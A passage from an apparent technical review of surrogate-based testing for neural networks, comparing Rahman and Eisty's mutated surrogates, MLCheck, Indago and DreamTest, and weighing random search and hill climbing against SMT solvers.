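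Rahman and Eisty also measured how many kinds of mistake each method found, such as a 7 read as a 1. They report that their method did better than most alternatives, but MaxP scored higher in 17 of the 24 settings. Six scores for other methods exceed the theoretical maximum here too.

Finally, they retrained the networks on the selected images and measured accuracy on altered images they had set aside. Their method raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for random choice. The difference is due to three settings, all using VGG-16 with FGSM images of digits, in which retraining on the method's selection lowered accuracy by 10 to 28 points. Without them, the average gain would be 12.9 points for the method and 10.8 for random choice.

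Even with better results, the method would not be a direct replacement for an SMT solver. MLCheck creates inputs that break a property chosen by the user, whereas the mutated surrogates only rank existing images. A fault is any wrong label, so somebody must know the right one, which here is the label of the original image. Both attacks also normally use the gradients of the network under attack to alter an image. Rahman and Eisty ran them on the model under test, so ranking the images treats the model as a black box, but creating them does not. A tester without the weights could attack the surrogate instead, and the resulting images might also mislead the model, but the experiment does not test this.

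### Gains and losses without the solver

Without a solver, the tester can miss violations in the surrogate. Suppose a surrogate breaks a property on one input in a million. A committee that draws 1,000 random inputs in each of 60 rounds has about a 6% chance of drawing an input that violates the property. A solver doesn't rely on random draws, so if it finishes, it either finds a violation, however small the violating region is, or proves that the surrogate has none.

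Hill climbing does better than random sampling if the score rises steadily towards the violation, as in the income example. It fails where the score is flat, as it is within each box of a decision tree. Decision trees are therefore among the hardest surrogates for hill climbing, although they are the easiest for a solver.

A search can test properties of pairs of inputs without a solver, but it has to build each pair by copying one input and changing part of the copy, as in the income example. LIMI does this when it searches a generative model for unfair decisions. The experiments with committees, Indago, DreamTest and mutated surrogates all test single inputs or single attempts. For instance, Indago's log records whether the agent crashed, but not whether it parks at least as well when there are fewer cars in the way. Testing that would require a score that compares two predictions.

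In return, the surrogate can be much larger and of almost any kind. LeNet-5 reads all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, while MLCheck's trojan experiment used images of 100 pixels. DreamTest's world model can follow the humanoid for 300 steps. To give the same model to an SMT solver, a tester would have to write out its constraints in one formula, once for each of the 300 steps, including the nonlinear functions in its recurrent units.

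The tester can also use ordinary code to reject invalid inputs. Biagiola and Tonella's driving tracks must not cross themselves or turn too sharply, and no car may be parked in the space where the parking agent is supposed to stop. Indago checks such rules after each change and discards any situation that breaks them. A short program can check whether a track crosses itself, but the rule would be awkward to express in linear arithmetic because each curve's position depends on sines and cosines of the angles before it.
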